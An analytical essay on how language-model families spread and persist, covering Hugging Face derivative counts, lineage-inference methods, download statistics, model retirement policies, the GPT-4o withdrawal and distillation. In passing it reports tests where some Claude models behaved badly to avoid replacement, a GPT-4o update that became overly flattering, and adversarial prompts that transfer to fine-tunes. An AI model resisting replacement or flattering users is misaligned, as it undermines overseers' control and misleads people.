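Lambert and Brand define a derivative more strictly. They count a model only if its tag names one of the language models they track, and they exclude re-uploads for personal computers, which removes many of the copies that rarely have derivatives of their own. For each month, they calculate the share of new derivatives based on each developer's models.

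By this measure, developers' preferred starting point changed twice in about two years. European models, mostly from the French company Mistral, fell from 58% of new derivatives in January 2024 to 4% by February 2026. Llama had 25% in November 2023, before it rose to 44% and fell to 11% as described earlier, while Qwen climbed from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Lambert and Brand consider the release of Qwen 2.5 in September 2024 the turning point. They also write that Qwen was the most popular base as early as June 2024, but September is the safer date because they attribute June's unusual figures mostly to spam, some of which had more than five downloads and so passed their filter.

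A family's share of new derivatives doesn't measure how many descendants it is gaining. If developers overall made four times as many derivatives in February 2026 as in August 2024, then Llama, with a quarter of its former share, gained as many new descendants as at its peak. The growth factor depends on the number of descendants per existing model, which can hold steady while the family's share falls.

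Hugging Face publishes totals instead, and like lifetime downloads these hardly ever fall. Its summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, gives the August total of 151,448 Qwen derivatives and a growth rate of 180 to 210 a day over the first seven months of the year. *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the autumn report from 凤凰网, puts the total at more than 170,000 by the end of November, which fits that rate. The March total of more than 113,000 (Hugging Face, 2026) fits less well, because reaching the August total from there would take over 250 new models a day. The March count probably used older data or a narrower rule.

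The two approaches also rank families differently. Google comes second in Hugging Face's August totals, with 82,506 derivatives to Llama's 32,000 or so. Lambert and Brand found that Google's Gemma had about the same share of new derivatives as Llama over the preceding year. Hugging Face hosts every kind of model, so its total for Google probably includes years of fine-tunes of BERT, a text-analysis model from 2018. Lambert and Brand count only models that generate text.

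Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in an emailed statement that Qwen has over 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's August count of 151,448. Part of the difference may come from other websites, since developers also share models on ModelScope, which Alibaba runs. The counting rule may matter just as much. In March, Hugging Face's total rose from 113,000 to over 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. The same ratio would raise the August count to about 268,000, closing most of the gap without counting models on other websites.

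Automation may soon make all these totals harder to interpret. In September 2026, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face, counting datasets and apps as well as models. As agents do more of the uploading, an upload becomes weaker evidence that a person thought a model worth adapting.

### Missing and mistaken parents

Every count so far depends on the parent tags. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that these tags are optional and that nobody verifies them. Errors can happen without dishonesty: a developer can forget the tag or enter the wrong model, and a third party can re-upload somebody else's work without its history.

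A missing parent tag turns a descendant into the root of a new family and lowers its parent's count of children. If a developer fine-tunes someone else's fine-tune but names the famous original as the parent, the original appears to have an extra child, the model in between appears childless, and the tree looks shallower than it is. Some of the 79% of fine-tunes that appear to be first-generation may be later descendants mislabelled this way.

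Researchers can check a model's lineage from its weights, because fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly and so leaves them much closer to the parent's than to an unrelated model's. MoTHer, a 2025 method described by Ogawa and colleagues, uses the distance between weights to decide which models to link. To decide which of two linked models came first, it uses kurtosis, a statistic that measures how common extreme values are among the weights. It then finds the tree that best fits these measurements. Customers of a closed model can't use this method because they don't have the weights. Other methods compare models' outputs instead, but similarity is symmetric, so it can't show which model is the parent.

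Ogawa and colleagues' own method, TRACE-Edge, recovers the direction without access to the weights. It needs only the probability that each model assigns to a given answer. Fine-tuning on a set of examples raises the probability of the answers in that set, and the model's descendants tend to inherit the increase. For each task, the method takes some examples and calculates

δ(f → m) = average of (S_m − S_f)

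where S_m is the average log-probability per token that model m assigns to the correct answer, and S_f is the same for model f.

Suppose a developer trains a base model on medical questions, and somebody then trains the result on legal questions. From the medical model to the legal one, the gain δ is large for law and close to zero for medicine. From the base model to the legal one, δ is large for both, which suggests that a step is missing. From the legal model back to the medical one, δ is negative for law. A child should therefore show a clear gain over its true parent on exactly one task. TRACE-Edge scores every ordered pair of models by how well it fits this pattern, then finds the tree with the highest total score.

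The researchers tested the method on 25 small trees they built from three base models and seven tasks. Using the original training examples, it identified the correct parent 74% of the time. In a tree of seven models, that means finding four or five of the six parents, compared with one by guessing. With fresh examples of the same kind, it still did better on average than a method based on output similarity.

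Conditions on Hugging Face are much less favourable. The method assumes that the investigator knows every task on which anyone trained a model in the tree and has suitable examples of each. It also assumes that no intermediate model is missing, that each step involved a single task, and that nobody merged two models. The standard version also requires knowing the root, though the paper gives a way to estimate it. Every step in the tests used the same training settings. Real families contain private and deleted models, mixed training data and merges, and the largest have over 100,000 members. The method is better suited to narrower jobs, such as checking whether a contractor built a model from the agreed base.

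The experiment is still better evidence of heredity than the metadata, because it measures what the models do. TRACE-Edge could not beat guessing by so much unless fine-tunes kept some effects of their ancestors' training. Fine-tunes can also inherit weaknesses. Ogawa and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Tan and colleagues on adversarial prompts, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave. Prompts tuned against a base model worked better on its fine-tunes than prompts tuned against unrelated models.

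## How long open weights stay in use

A lineage can also grow by keeping the models it already has. The growth factor includes this as s, the chance that a model in use now will still be in use one period later. For an open-weight model, s depends on everyone who holds a copy.

Once a developer releases weights, it can't recall them. Deleting the repository stops new downloads from that page, but copies on other machines keep working without the developer's permission or an internet connection. Other people also republish the weights. By August 2026, Hugging Face hosted 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a format for running models on personal computers, and according to The AI Wire the Qwen team had published only 54 of them. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, points out that free tools such as Ollama and vLLM let researchers run archived weights indefinitely.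 The provider of a closed model, by contrast, can alter or retire it.

Model weights can stay in storage for many years after anyone last runs them, and some stored copies may never be run at all. An automated program may also download weights every day without generating any text. Nobody counts stored copies, and only those who run a model know how much text it processes. Download counts are public, so most of the evidence concerns downloads.

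### Old, small models lead the download counts

Downloads are concentrated in a small fraction of models. In March 2026 Hugging Face reported that the top 200 models, about 0.01% of the total, had 49.6% of all downloads. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* covers the 3,000 most-downloaded models on 9 July 2026. The first had 9.1% of the sample's downloads, the top ten 24.8% and the top hundred 53.4%.

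Hugging Face's figures for unpopular models are less consistent. The share of models with fewer than 200 lifetime downloads was about half in the March report and 85.6% in the August one. The site's growth can't explain the difference, because even if every model uploaded in between had stayed below 200, the share would have reached only about two thirds. The two reports probably count models or downloads differently.

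None of the 25 models with the most downloads between January and August 2026 came out that year, and The AI Wire dates thirteen of them to 2022. Some may be older, because Hugging Face only began recording creation dates in March 2022. According to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*, an analyst's reading of recent platform data, the ranking counts only downloads made during 2026, so the old models didn't lead it just because they had more years to accumulate downloads.

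The best-known of them, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had about 1.55 billion downloads in those seven months. It is an embedding model, which converts a piece of text into a list of numbers (384 here) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Search software uses these lists to find relevant passages. The model has only about 23 million weights and runs on almost any computer. Among models with a declared size, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for about 1%.

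Some old text-generating models also remain near the top of their size classes. Lambert and Brand list Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, from December 2023, with 58.7 million downloads by May 2026, close to the 63 million for Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba released in April 2025. Llama-2-7b, from July 2023, had 31.2 million. These are lifetime totals, so a model that was very popular in 2024 could stay high on the list for some time after most users had left.

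### Faster turnover among chat models

OpenRouter's data, which measure text processed, show much quicker changes. Llama's fall from over a third of open-model tokens to zero in 2025 was extreme, but other leaders also lost share. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 processed up to 75.6% of the tokens in June 2025, but DeepSeek's share was down to 31.1% by January 2026. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, had 27.2% by January.

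The figures cover only each month's top ten models, so Llama could have been used considerably and still show zero. For example, if the tenth model had 2% of the tokens, five Llama models with 1.5% each would all have been left out, despite having 7.5% in total.

Downloads of most new models also fade quickly. Hugging Face reported that engagement tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. A few models could still last much longer. If 99 models last five weeks and one lasts two years, the mean is about six weeks. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024), a literature review with some new measurements, found significantly higher turnover on Hugging Face than on sites that host ordinary software packages.

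Some newer models keep attracting downloads after launch. Lambert and Brand compare each model's total downloads with the tenth-highest total among models of similar size at the same age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025, was at 19 times this benchmark after a week and 20 times after 180 days. MiniMax M2.1 started at about four times the benchmark and was below it by day 90. DeepSeek OCR, which reads text from images, fell from 12.7 times the benchmark after a week to 2.3 times after 180 days. But it was still gaining about 96,000 downloads a day in its fourth to sixth months, roughly half the rate of its third and fourth weeks.

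Trišović measured use by counting scientific papers that used a language model in their methods. The sample covers 62 models and 108,514 papers that cite them. An AI classifier judged that 22,504 of the papers had used a model and that the rest had only mentioned one. For each model, Trišović fitted a curve to the number of papers using it each year, and defined its lifespan as the time the curve stayed above half its peak. Lifespan fell 23% with each later year of release, a rate that halves it in under three years. Models from 2019 peaked after about four years, and those from 2023 after about 18 months.

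Once Trišović accounted for release year, openness made little difference to how long a model stayed in use. Researchers could have kept running the open models but moved on anyway, so being able to keep a model forever doesn't seem to make people use it much longer.

The evidence for the most recent models is weak. A model from 2023 has only three yearly counts, and the study fits a parabola, which can pass exactly through any three points. Part of the model's estimated decline may also be a projection beyond 2025. When Trišović requires a longer record, which excludes the newest models, the trend remains but is somewhat weaker. Researchers may also stop citing a model once its use becomes routine, which would make old models' lives look shorter than they were.

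### Users who stay with a model

Total usage can hide whether a model keeps its users or loses them and attracts new ones. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by grouping OpenRouter users into monthly cohorts for each model and tracking how many came back in later months. Its authors work at OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z. The full dataset covers more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from the 13 months to November 2025.

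Most cohorts shrank quickly, but a few early ones lasted. About 40% of the users in the May 2025 cohort of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet were still active in the fifth month, as were about 40% of the June cohort of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Later cohorts of the same models kept a far smaller share of their users. Aubakirova and colleagues call this pattern the "Cinderella glass slipper" effect. They argue that some users have a task no earlier model could do, and that once a new model can do it, these users build their systems around that model and have little reason to try the next one.

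Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro are closed models, so these results are little evidence of how long open weights stay in use. Among the open models, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick retained no cohort of users well. Retention of DeepSeek's cohorts was erratic, and some users left and returned. For example, retention of DeepSeek R1's April 2025 cohort rose again around the third month. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that these users had tried alternatives and found DeepSeek better for their purposes.

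The retention figures are useful, but the explanation is largely untested. The researchers couldn't see users' prompts or the models' answers, so they couldn't check whether the loyal users had a task that earlier models failed at. People who try a model in its first month may simply be heavier users than those who arrive later. The figures also count anyone who moves from OpenRouter to Anthropic's own service as lost, even if they still use Claude. Even in the two best cohorts, most users were inactive by the fifth month.

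Aubakirova and colleagues also describe the open-model market as having "low switching friction", because new models gained large shares within weeks, but they attribute the lasting cohorts to high switching costs. Both can be true for different users. Someone chatting for fun can switch models with one click, whereas a company may have to rebuild and retest a product.

### What keeps a model in place

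Software usually refers to a model by its exact name. A program that loads Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 will by default keep loading it after better models appear, until somebody finds time to edit the code. Developers can also pin a particular revision, so that updates to the model's repository don't affect their program.

Embedding models are harder to replace, because their users store the output. A company with ten million documents runs each one through the model once and saves the resulting lists of numbers. When a customer searches, the model converts the query into a list too, and the software finds the stored lists closest to it. This works only if the same model processed the query and the documents. Suppose one model represents "dog" as (1, 0) and "car" as (0, 1), while another does the reverse. Both distinguish dogs from cars, but if the company switches to the second model for queries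 and keeps its old document lists, a search for dogs will return cars. To change models safely, the company has to process all ten million documents again.

Chat models usually take and return ordinary text, so their users can switch models without converting stored data. They still have to repeat their tests, because a new model may score better overall yet format its answers differently or fail on cases the old one handled. Trišović describes repeated migration and re-validation as a burden on scientists, and expects it to be heaviest for those with small budgets, including many in the social sciences and humanities. Scientists also have a reason to keep an inferior model, since switching midway through a study could make the results impossible to compare.

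Tutorials bring new users to old models. The introductory example for Sentence Transformers, a popular programming library for embeddings, loads all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Many beginners copy such code and keep the model because it works. Coding assistants trained on those tutorials may well recommend it too.

theCUBE Research attributes the persistence of old models mainly to this kind of integration. That fits the contrast between embedding models and chat models, since stored embeddings make replacement particularly expensive. Still, the analysis infers the cause from download counts, and there are other possible reasons. A small model may already be good enough for simple search, leaving little to gain from a better one. To the extent that integration is the reason, a high s reflects where people installed a model and when, and may have little to do with how the model behaves.

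Applications tend to use one model at a time, even where switching is easy. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), a finance paper with data on OpenRouter, reports that only 35.8% of applications there used two or more models in the latest month. These monthly figures don't measure how many applications still use the same model a year later.

### Lasting names and lasting weights

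Developers keep their position longer than individual models do. The same paper ranks models and developers on OpenRouter by customer spending and measures how many of the top ten are still there some weeks later.

| Weeks later | Models still in the top ten | Developers still in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70% | 92% |
| 8 | 50% | 86.7% |
| 12 | 35% | 80% |

These figures include closed models. Part of the gap exists only because far fewer developers than models compete for ten places. But a developer can also keep its place by releasing a successor that takes customers from its old model and leaves the developer's total unchanged.

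The Qwen family has grown through both new and old weights. Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, Qwen 3 in April 2025 and Qwen 3.5 in February 2026. Lambert and Brand counted 153.6 million Qwen downloads that month, up from 87.5 million in December. Six small Qwen 3 models accounted for 32.9 million of the February downloads, or about a fifth. By May, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had more than twice as many lifetime downloads as Qwen3-8B, although it had been available for seven months longer.

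An analyst who treated Qwen as one long-lived model would count each new version as survival of the old one, and so set s too high and b too low in the growth factor. This error matters for any trait that depends on the weights. A habit that Qwen 2.5 picked up in training lasts as long as people run Qwen 2.5, but it appears in Qwen 3.5 only if Alibaba's data or methods reproduce it.

### What a download count measures

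Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site measures downloads by counting requests for one or more designated files, usually a small settings file called config.json. It includes both GET requests, which fetch the file, and HEAD requests, which ask only for information about it. The total is therefore not a count of completed copies of the weights. A program that already has the weights can add a download by checking whether the settings have changed, and a cloud company that keeps its own copy and serves it to thousands of customers may add none.

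For a small model in automated software, the count may be closer to the number of times programs start than to the number of copies. That makes it a rough sign of use, but it also depends on how people configure their software.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts each user only once and puts Hugging Face's cumulative total at 1.7 billion unique downloads. On the ordinary count, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone nearly matched that in seven months of 2026, so a great many of its downloads must have been repeats. AI World, a site that charts Hugging Face data, also notes that some people download models repeatedly to make them look more popular. Large models such as DeepSeek-R1 rank much higher when each user is counted once. The 83% share for models with fewer than a billion weights therefore probably overstates their share of users.

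Even the leading family differs between download counts and token counts. Qwen had several times as many downloads as DeepSeek by early 2026. But on OpenRouter, Aubakirova and colleagues counted 14.37 trillion tokens for DeepSeek between November 2024 and November 2025, against 5.59 trillion for Qwen and 3.96 trillion for Llama. Many people run small Qwen models on their own machines, where OpenRouter can't count the tokens, while few can run a full-size DeepSeek model at home. Each ranking therefore leaves out a large part of the market that the other covers.

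Companies also publish download totals that cover different periods. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* treats Alibaba's claim of more than 3 billion downloads as an exaggeration because Hugging Face's August report gives 2.045 billion. Both figures could be correct, since Hugging Face's covers only 2026, whereas Alibaba's seems to be a lifetime total that may include other websites.

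Even lifetime download totals, which should never fall, have fallen. *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), a thread on Hugging Face's forum, includes daily readings for three models in June. In five days, the total for Qwen3.5-4B dropped from 19.7 million to 18.0 million, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell by 10.4%. The person who started the thread estimates daily downloads by subtracting the previous day's total from the current one, and so had been getting negative numbers. A Hugging Face employee replied that the team knew about the issue and was working on it.

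Better data may already exist, because according to the same thread, organisations on Hugging Face's most expensive plan can get request-level access logs for the models they publish. If the logs distinguish one user from another, Alibaba or Meta could use them to estimate how many of the people who loaded a model in January were still loading it in June.

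## How developers retire and preserve closed models

A closed model stays in use only as long as its developer runs it, so that one company can cut s, the model's chance of staying in use for another period, from nearly 1 to 0 on a date it chooses.

Other companies' software uses a model through an application programming interface (API), where the model usually has a dated snapshot, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, that stays the same for as long as it is available. An undated alias points to the newest version, so a program that uses one can get a different model from one day to the next.

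Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists four stages. An active model has full support, a legacy model gets no more updates, a deprecated model is in its notice period, and all requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets a minimum of six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but OpenAI can retire previews with as little as two weeks' notice. Google blocks new customers from using a model one month before its retirement date.

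When OpenAI retires a model, it also shuts down the model's descendants, the versions that customers have fine-tuned from it. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new work, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers won't be able to make new fine-tunes there.

Developers disclose little about what happens to a model's weights after they retire it. Google describes retired models as "permanently deactivated", which leaves open whether it deletes the weights. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, so it must keep the weights of at least some retired models. Platforms run by other companies, such as Amazon Bedrock, set their own retirement schedules and may serve a Claude model after Anthropic has stopped.

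### Time in service

These are the API dates for twelve prominent models, four from each company.

| Model | Release | Retirement | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1.0 | 14 Mar 2023 | 6 Nov 2024 | 20 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 13 Jun 2023 | 23 Oct 2026 | 40 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 15 Feb 2024 | 21 Apr 2025 | 14 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 5 Jan 2026 | 22 |
| GPT-4o (first version) | 13 May 2024 | 23 Oct 2026 | 29 |
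| Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version) | 24 May 2024 | 24 May 2025 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 Feb 2025 | 1 Jun 2026 | 16 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 Jun 2026 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 Jun 2025 | 1 Dec 2026 | 17 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 | 14 |

Most of the OpenAI and Anthropic release dates come from the snapshot names and can be a few days early. The date for Claude 1.0 comes from endoflife.date, a community tracker. The end date for Gemini 2.5 Pro is the day Google began sending the model's requests to a newer model, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

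The median time in service is about 17 months. It is 21 months for the six models from 2023 and 2024, and 16 for the six from 2025. This overstates the decline, because a model from 2025 can be in the table only if its developer has already set a retirement date. Anthropic's Sonnet models allow a fairer comparison, since every version from Sonnet 3 to Sonnet 4.5 now has one. In order of release, their service lives are 17, 16, 12, 12, 13 and 14 months, so service lives at Anthropic shortened for models released in late 2024 and have lengthened slightly since. OpenAI's have fallen much further, from 40 months for GPT-4 to 16 for GPT-5. Google's grew, partly because it extended some of them, including that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it had originally scheduled to retire after exactly one year.

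In 2026, Google also began replacing some models within months. According to the Gemini API changelog, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May and replaced it on 8 October. Gemini 3.7 Flash lasted eight weeks, from 13 August to 8 October, although Google had advertised an introductory price for it through December. Gemini 4 Argon became generally available on 13 October, and Google will replace it with Gemini 4 Carbon on 15 December, nine weeks later. Any 2026 model that has already been replaced must have been short-lived, so these three can't establish a typical lifetime for the year's releases. Still, every model in the table lasted at least a year.

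Google sends requests for these three models to the successor instead of rejecting them, so a customer's software that requests the old name keeps working but gets its responses from a different model. Someone who counted requests by name would think the old model was still in use.

### Why developers retire models

In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic says it retires models because the cost and complexity of keeping them available grow roughly in proportion to their number. A running model occupies the memory of expensive chips even when few people use it. If each model needed at least 16 chips to run, keeping 50 old models available would take at least 800.

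OpenAI has cited reliability, declining usage and a simpler choice for developers as reasons for retiring models. When it announced in May 2026 that o3 and GPT-4.5 would leave ChatGPT, it also said it wanted to serve its newer models better, according to its *Model Release Notes*. In September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, to save capacity, and told customers that the models were not deprecated. Six weeks later it deprecated 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, with 29 days' notice.

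None of these reasons is directly about a model's behaviour. Low usage might reflect behaviour if users prefer a newer model's manner or answers. But developers also decide which model is the default and who can select older ones, so they cause some of the decline in usage they later cite.

Behaviour has mattered most for new versions, and developers have withdrawn some of them quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update that had made the model overly flattering. In June, it withdrew an o4-mini snapshot less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. In both cases the older version stayed in service. OpenAI also reserves the right to shorten its notice periods over safety or compliance concerns.

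### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days from its release in May 2024 (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests spread on X under the hashtag #keep4o. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the model would return for Plus subscribers and that the company would "watch usage to determine how long to support it" (Willison, 2025). By 12 August, all paying users could select it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. In a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, Altman said it was a mistake to withdraw models so suddenly when people relied on them for their work.

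After restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI confirmed in September 2025 that ChatGPT might still switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. The company wrote that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now had improved personalities and controls for warmth. Business, enterprise and education customers could use GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

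Developers had GPT-4o for longer than ChatGPT users did. Its first snapshot stayed in the API until October 2026, and the last two text snapshots are due to be retired on 14 January 2027. The newer of those two is from November 2024. Wu points out that OpenAI never issued a dated snapshot of the later version that ChatGPT users had in 2025. Developers could reach that version only through an alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, which OpenAI closed on 17 February 2026.

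After the August protests, GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for another 190 days. Posting peaked around its final retirement in February, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. In August it had taken the model away from paying customers without warning, whereas by February it had given notice and could point to low usage and a successor it had designed to be warmer. Users seem to have been able to delay the retirement but not prevent it.

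The 0.1% figure probably understates demand for GPT-4o among paying customers, because it appears to cover all users and only paying customers could select the model after August. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying customers, which is still a small group to keep a separate model running for.

### What the protesters wanted

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts, published between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or complained about its replacement's performance, and 6% fell into both groups. Lai also found that posts about losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to demand rights or fair treatment (27.7% against 14.9%). The share was 52% among posts with the strongest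 language about coercion, such as "forced", but there were only 31 of these.

Wu's sample is much larger, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu classified the posts using GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its responses, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Of the 27,560 posts that made a specific demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions and 42% wanted access to the model. Fewer than 4% asked for long-term preservation or a way to run the model independently, for instance through open weights. These percentages are approximate, since Wu has so far checked the classification of reasons on only 200 posts and has not checked the classification of demands.

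People who post under a protest hashtag are unlikely to be typical users, and the average account in Wu's sample posted about ten times. The studies are good evidence that GPT-4o's behaviour mattered to the people who wanted to keep it. They provide much less evidence about why most users stopped using it, which may have been because ChatGPT switched them to another model.

It is also unclear whether the successors had lost what the protesters valued. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models, disputes the claim that the newer models had lost empathy and suggests interpreting the protest as grief over a broken attachment. If so, a successor with the same measurable warmth might still not satisfy these users, because they wanted the particular model they knew.

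Some critics thought users' attachment to GPT-4o was a reason to retire it. VentureBeat reported one argument that the model had become so good at pleasing people that its users resisted its retirement. OpenAI listed less unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's advantages over GPT-4o, but its retirement announcement cited usage and improved successors and did not mention safety. If emotional reliance did influence the decision, GPT-4o's warmth gave OpenAI a reason to retire it as well as leading some users to defend it.

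### Keeping the weights

Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of models it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It describes this as a small, low-cost step that would let it make old models available again. Its reasons include users' attachment to particular models, researchers' needs, the possibility that models have interests, and tests in which some Claude models behaved badly to avoid replacement. OpenAI and Google make no such promise in their deprecation policies.

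Anthropic also committed to interviewing each model about its development and use before retiring it, and to recording any preferences it expresses about future models. It did not commit to acting on those preferences. Anthropic tried the process with Claude Sonnet 3.6, a common name for the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which it retired in October 2025. The model was generally neutral about its retirement, but asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and to give more support to users attached to a retiring model. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a trial support page for those users.

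Anthropic removed seven more Claude models from its API between January and August 2026 and planned to remove Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. In *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them*, a personal blog post from May 2026, Hong treats the interviews as an established practice, but this is weak evidence that each model had one. Nobody outside the company can check the stored weights. The strongest test of Anthropic's promise to preserve them would be for it to return a retired model to service.

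A stored model affects the population of models in use only if somebody runs it again or makes a new model from it. Engineers can fine-tune or distil a stored model without offering the old one to the public again. Biologists face a similar question with dormant seeds in the soil, which they count because some will sprout. If a developer has a 2% chance each year of reviving a stored model, it has about an 18% chance of doing so within ten years, and no chance if it deletes the weights.

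Preserving every model doesn't select for any trait. When a company keeps all its released models, polite and rude ones survive in storage equally, so the covariance between survival and any trait in the Price equation is zero. Selection would begin when the company chose which models to revive or build on. Anthropic has said it is exploring ways to keep "select models" available after retirement. If it does, its criteria for choosing them could favour some traits over others.

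### What a successor inherits

When a developer retires a closed model, its users usually move to the successor. After GPT-4o left ChatGPT, existing conversations continued with newer models, and custom versions of ChatGPT automatically moved to the closest equivalent. A rival developer would have had to win over those users and rebuild their record of past conversations.

Developers can also pass on the old model's weights, its training data, the methods used to train it, or written guidance about how their models should behave. They disclose only some of what they pass on. OpenAI has said that o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3, and that ChatGPT's voice and image features used a base model similar to GPT-4o's. It described GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as the first to combine the training systems behind Codex and GPT-5. The model therefore has two parents, but OpenAI didn't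 specify in that description whether any weights came from either.

Written guidance is the easiest part for outsiders to track. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, and revised it at least three times between September and December 2025. The same document can guide successive models even if they share no weights, so a single edit can change a trait in all the developer's later models. The October revision is an example of this directed variation. It added a section discouraging language likely to increase users' isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, which works against some of the behaviour that GPT-4o's defenders wanted to keep.

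OpenAI also credits those users' feedback with shaping the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. On 22 January 2026, a week before announcing GPT-4o's retirement, it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by rewriting the instructions that set its default personality. An update on 10 February made the model's tone "more measured and grounded". Some of GPT-4o's warmth may therefore have survived in ChatGPT after the model's retirement, because people asked for it and engineers tried to reproduce it. The published guidance doesn't show how closely the models follow it, or how much of their manner comes from training data.

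Outsiders can sometimes infer that two versions of a model are more closely related. In November 2026, Google replaced a preview of its Gemini Embedding 2 model with the final version and told customers they did not need to reprocess their stored documents. Since unrelated embedding models are incompatible, the two versions must either share most of their weights or have been trained to produce matching outputs. Customers could check that the outputs match by running the same texts through both versions.

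Such comparisons are possible only while both models are available. The lineage test by Ogawa and colleagues, for example, needs answer probabilities, which nobody outside the company can obtain from a retired closed model. Retirement also affects research that uses closed models as tools. Wu used GPT-4o mini to classify the #keep4o posts, and OpenAI plans to shut that model down on 14 January 2027. After that, other researchers will need a different model to reclassify the posts.

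## Copying behaviour without copying weights

A developer that retires a closed model can't take back the answers its customers have saved. Anyone with enough of those answers can train another model on them and reproduce much of the original's behaviour without its weights. This process is called distillation, and researchers call the original model the teacher and the new one the student.

### Fitting a student to a teacher

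In the simplest version, a developer sends a large set of prompts to the teacher, discards wrong or badly written answers, and fine-tunes the student on the rest. At each position in an answer, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token. If q is its probability for the teacher's token, the loss at that position is −ln q. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average loss.

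A developer who can also see the teacher's probabilities can fit the student to all of them at once. The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up p × ln(p / q) over every possible next token, where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and only three continuations are possible:

| Next word | Teacher (p) | Student (q) |
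|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Sydney | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Melbourne | 0.1 | 0.2 |

If the teacher writes "Canberra", the text loss is −ln 0.4, or 0.92. It falls to 0.36 when the student reaches the teacher's 0.7, and keeps falling if the student becomes more certain than the teacher. The divergence is 0.18 and reaches zero only when all three probabilities match. With enough answers, fitting to text also leads the student to match the teacher's probabilities, because the teacher writes "Sydney" a fifth of the time. But one answer gives the student much less information than a full set of probabilities.

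In on-policy distillation, the student model generates the text and the teacher model only supplies its probabilities for each next token, so the student trains on its own mistakes. Customers of a closed model usually can't get the full probabilities, so rivals train mostly on the text it outputs. The developer's engineers can use any form of distillation.

### What passes on and what gets lost

DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, works through problems at length before answering. DeepSeek produced this behaviour with reinforcement learning, rewarding a base model for correct final answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% in a first version trained without worked examples. DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers, and these outperformed the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same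 models.

*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) also points out that distillation improved the small models more than the same reinforcement learning would have. Two of them, with 32 and 70 billion weights, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on some coding and mathematics tasks.

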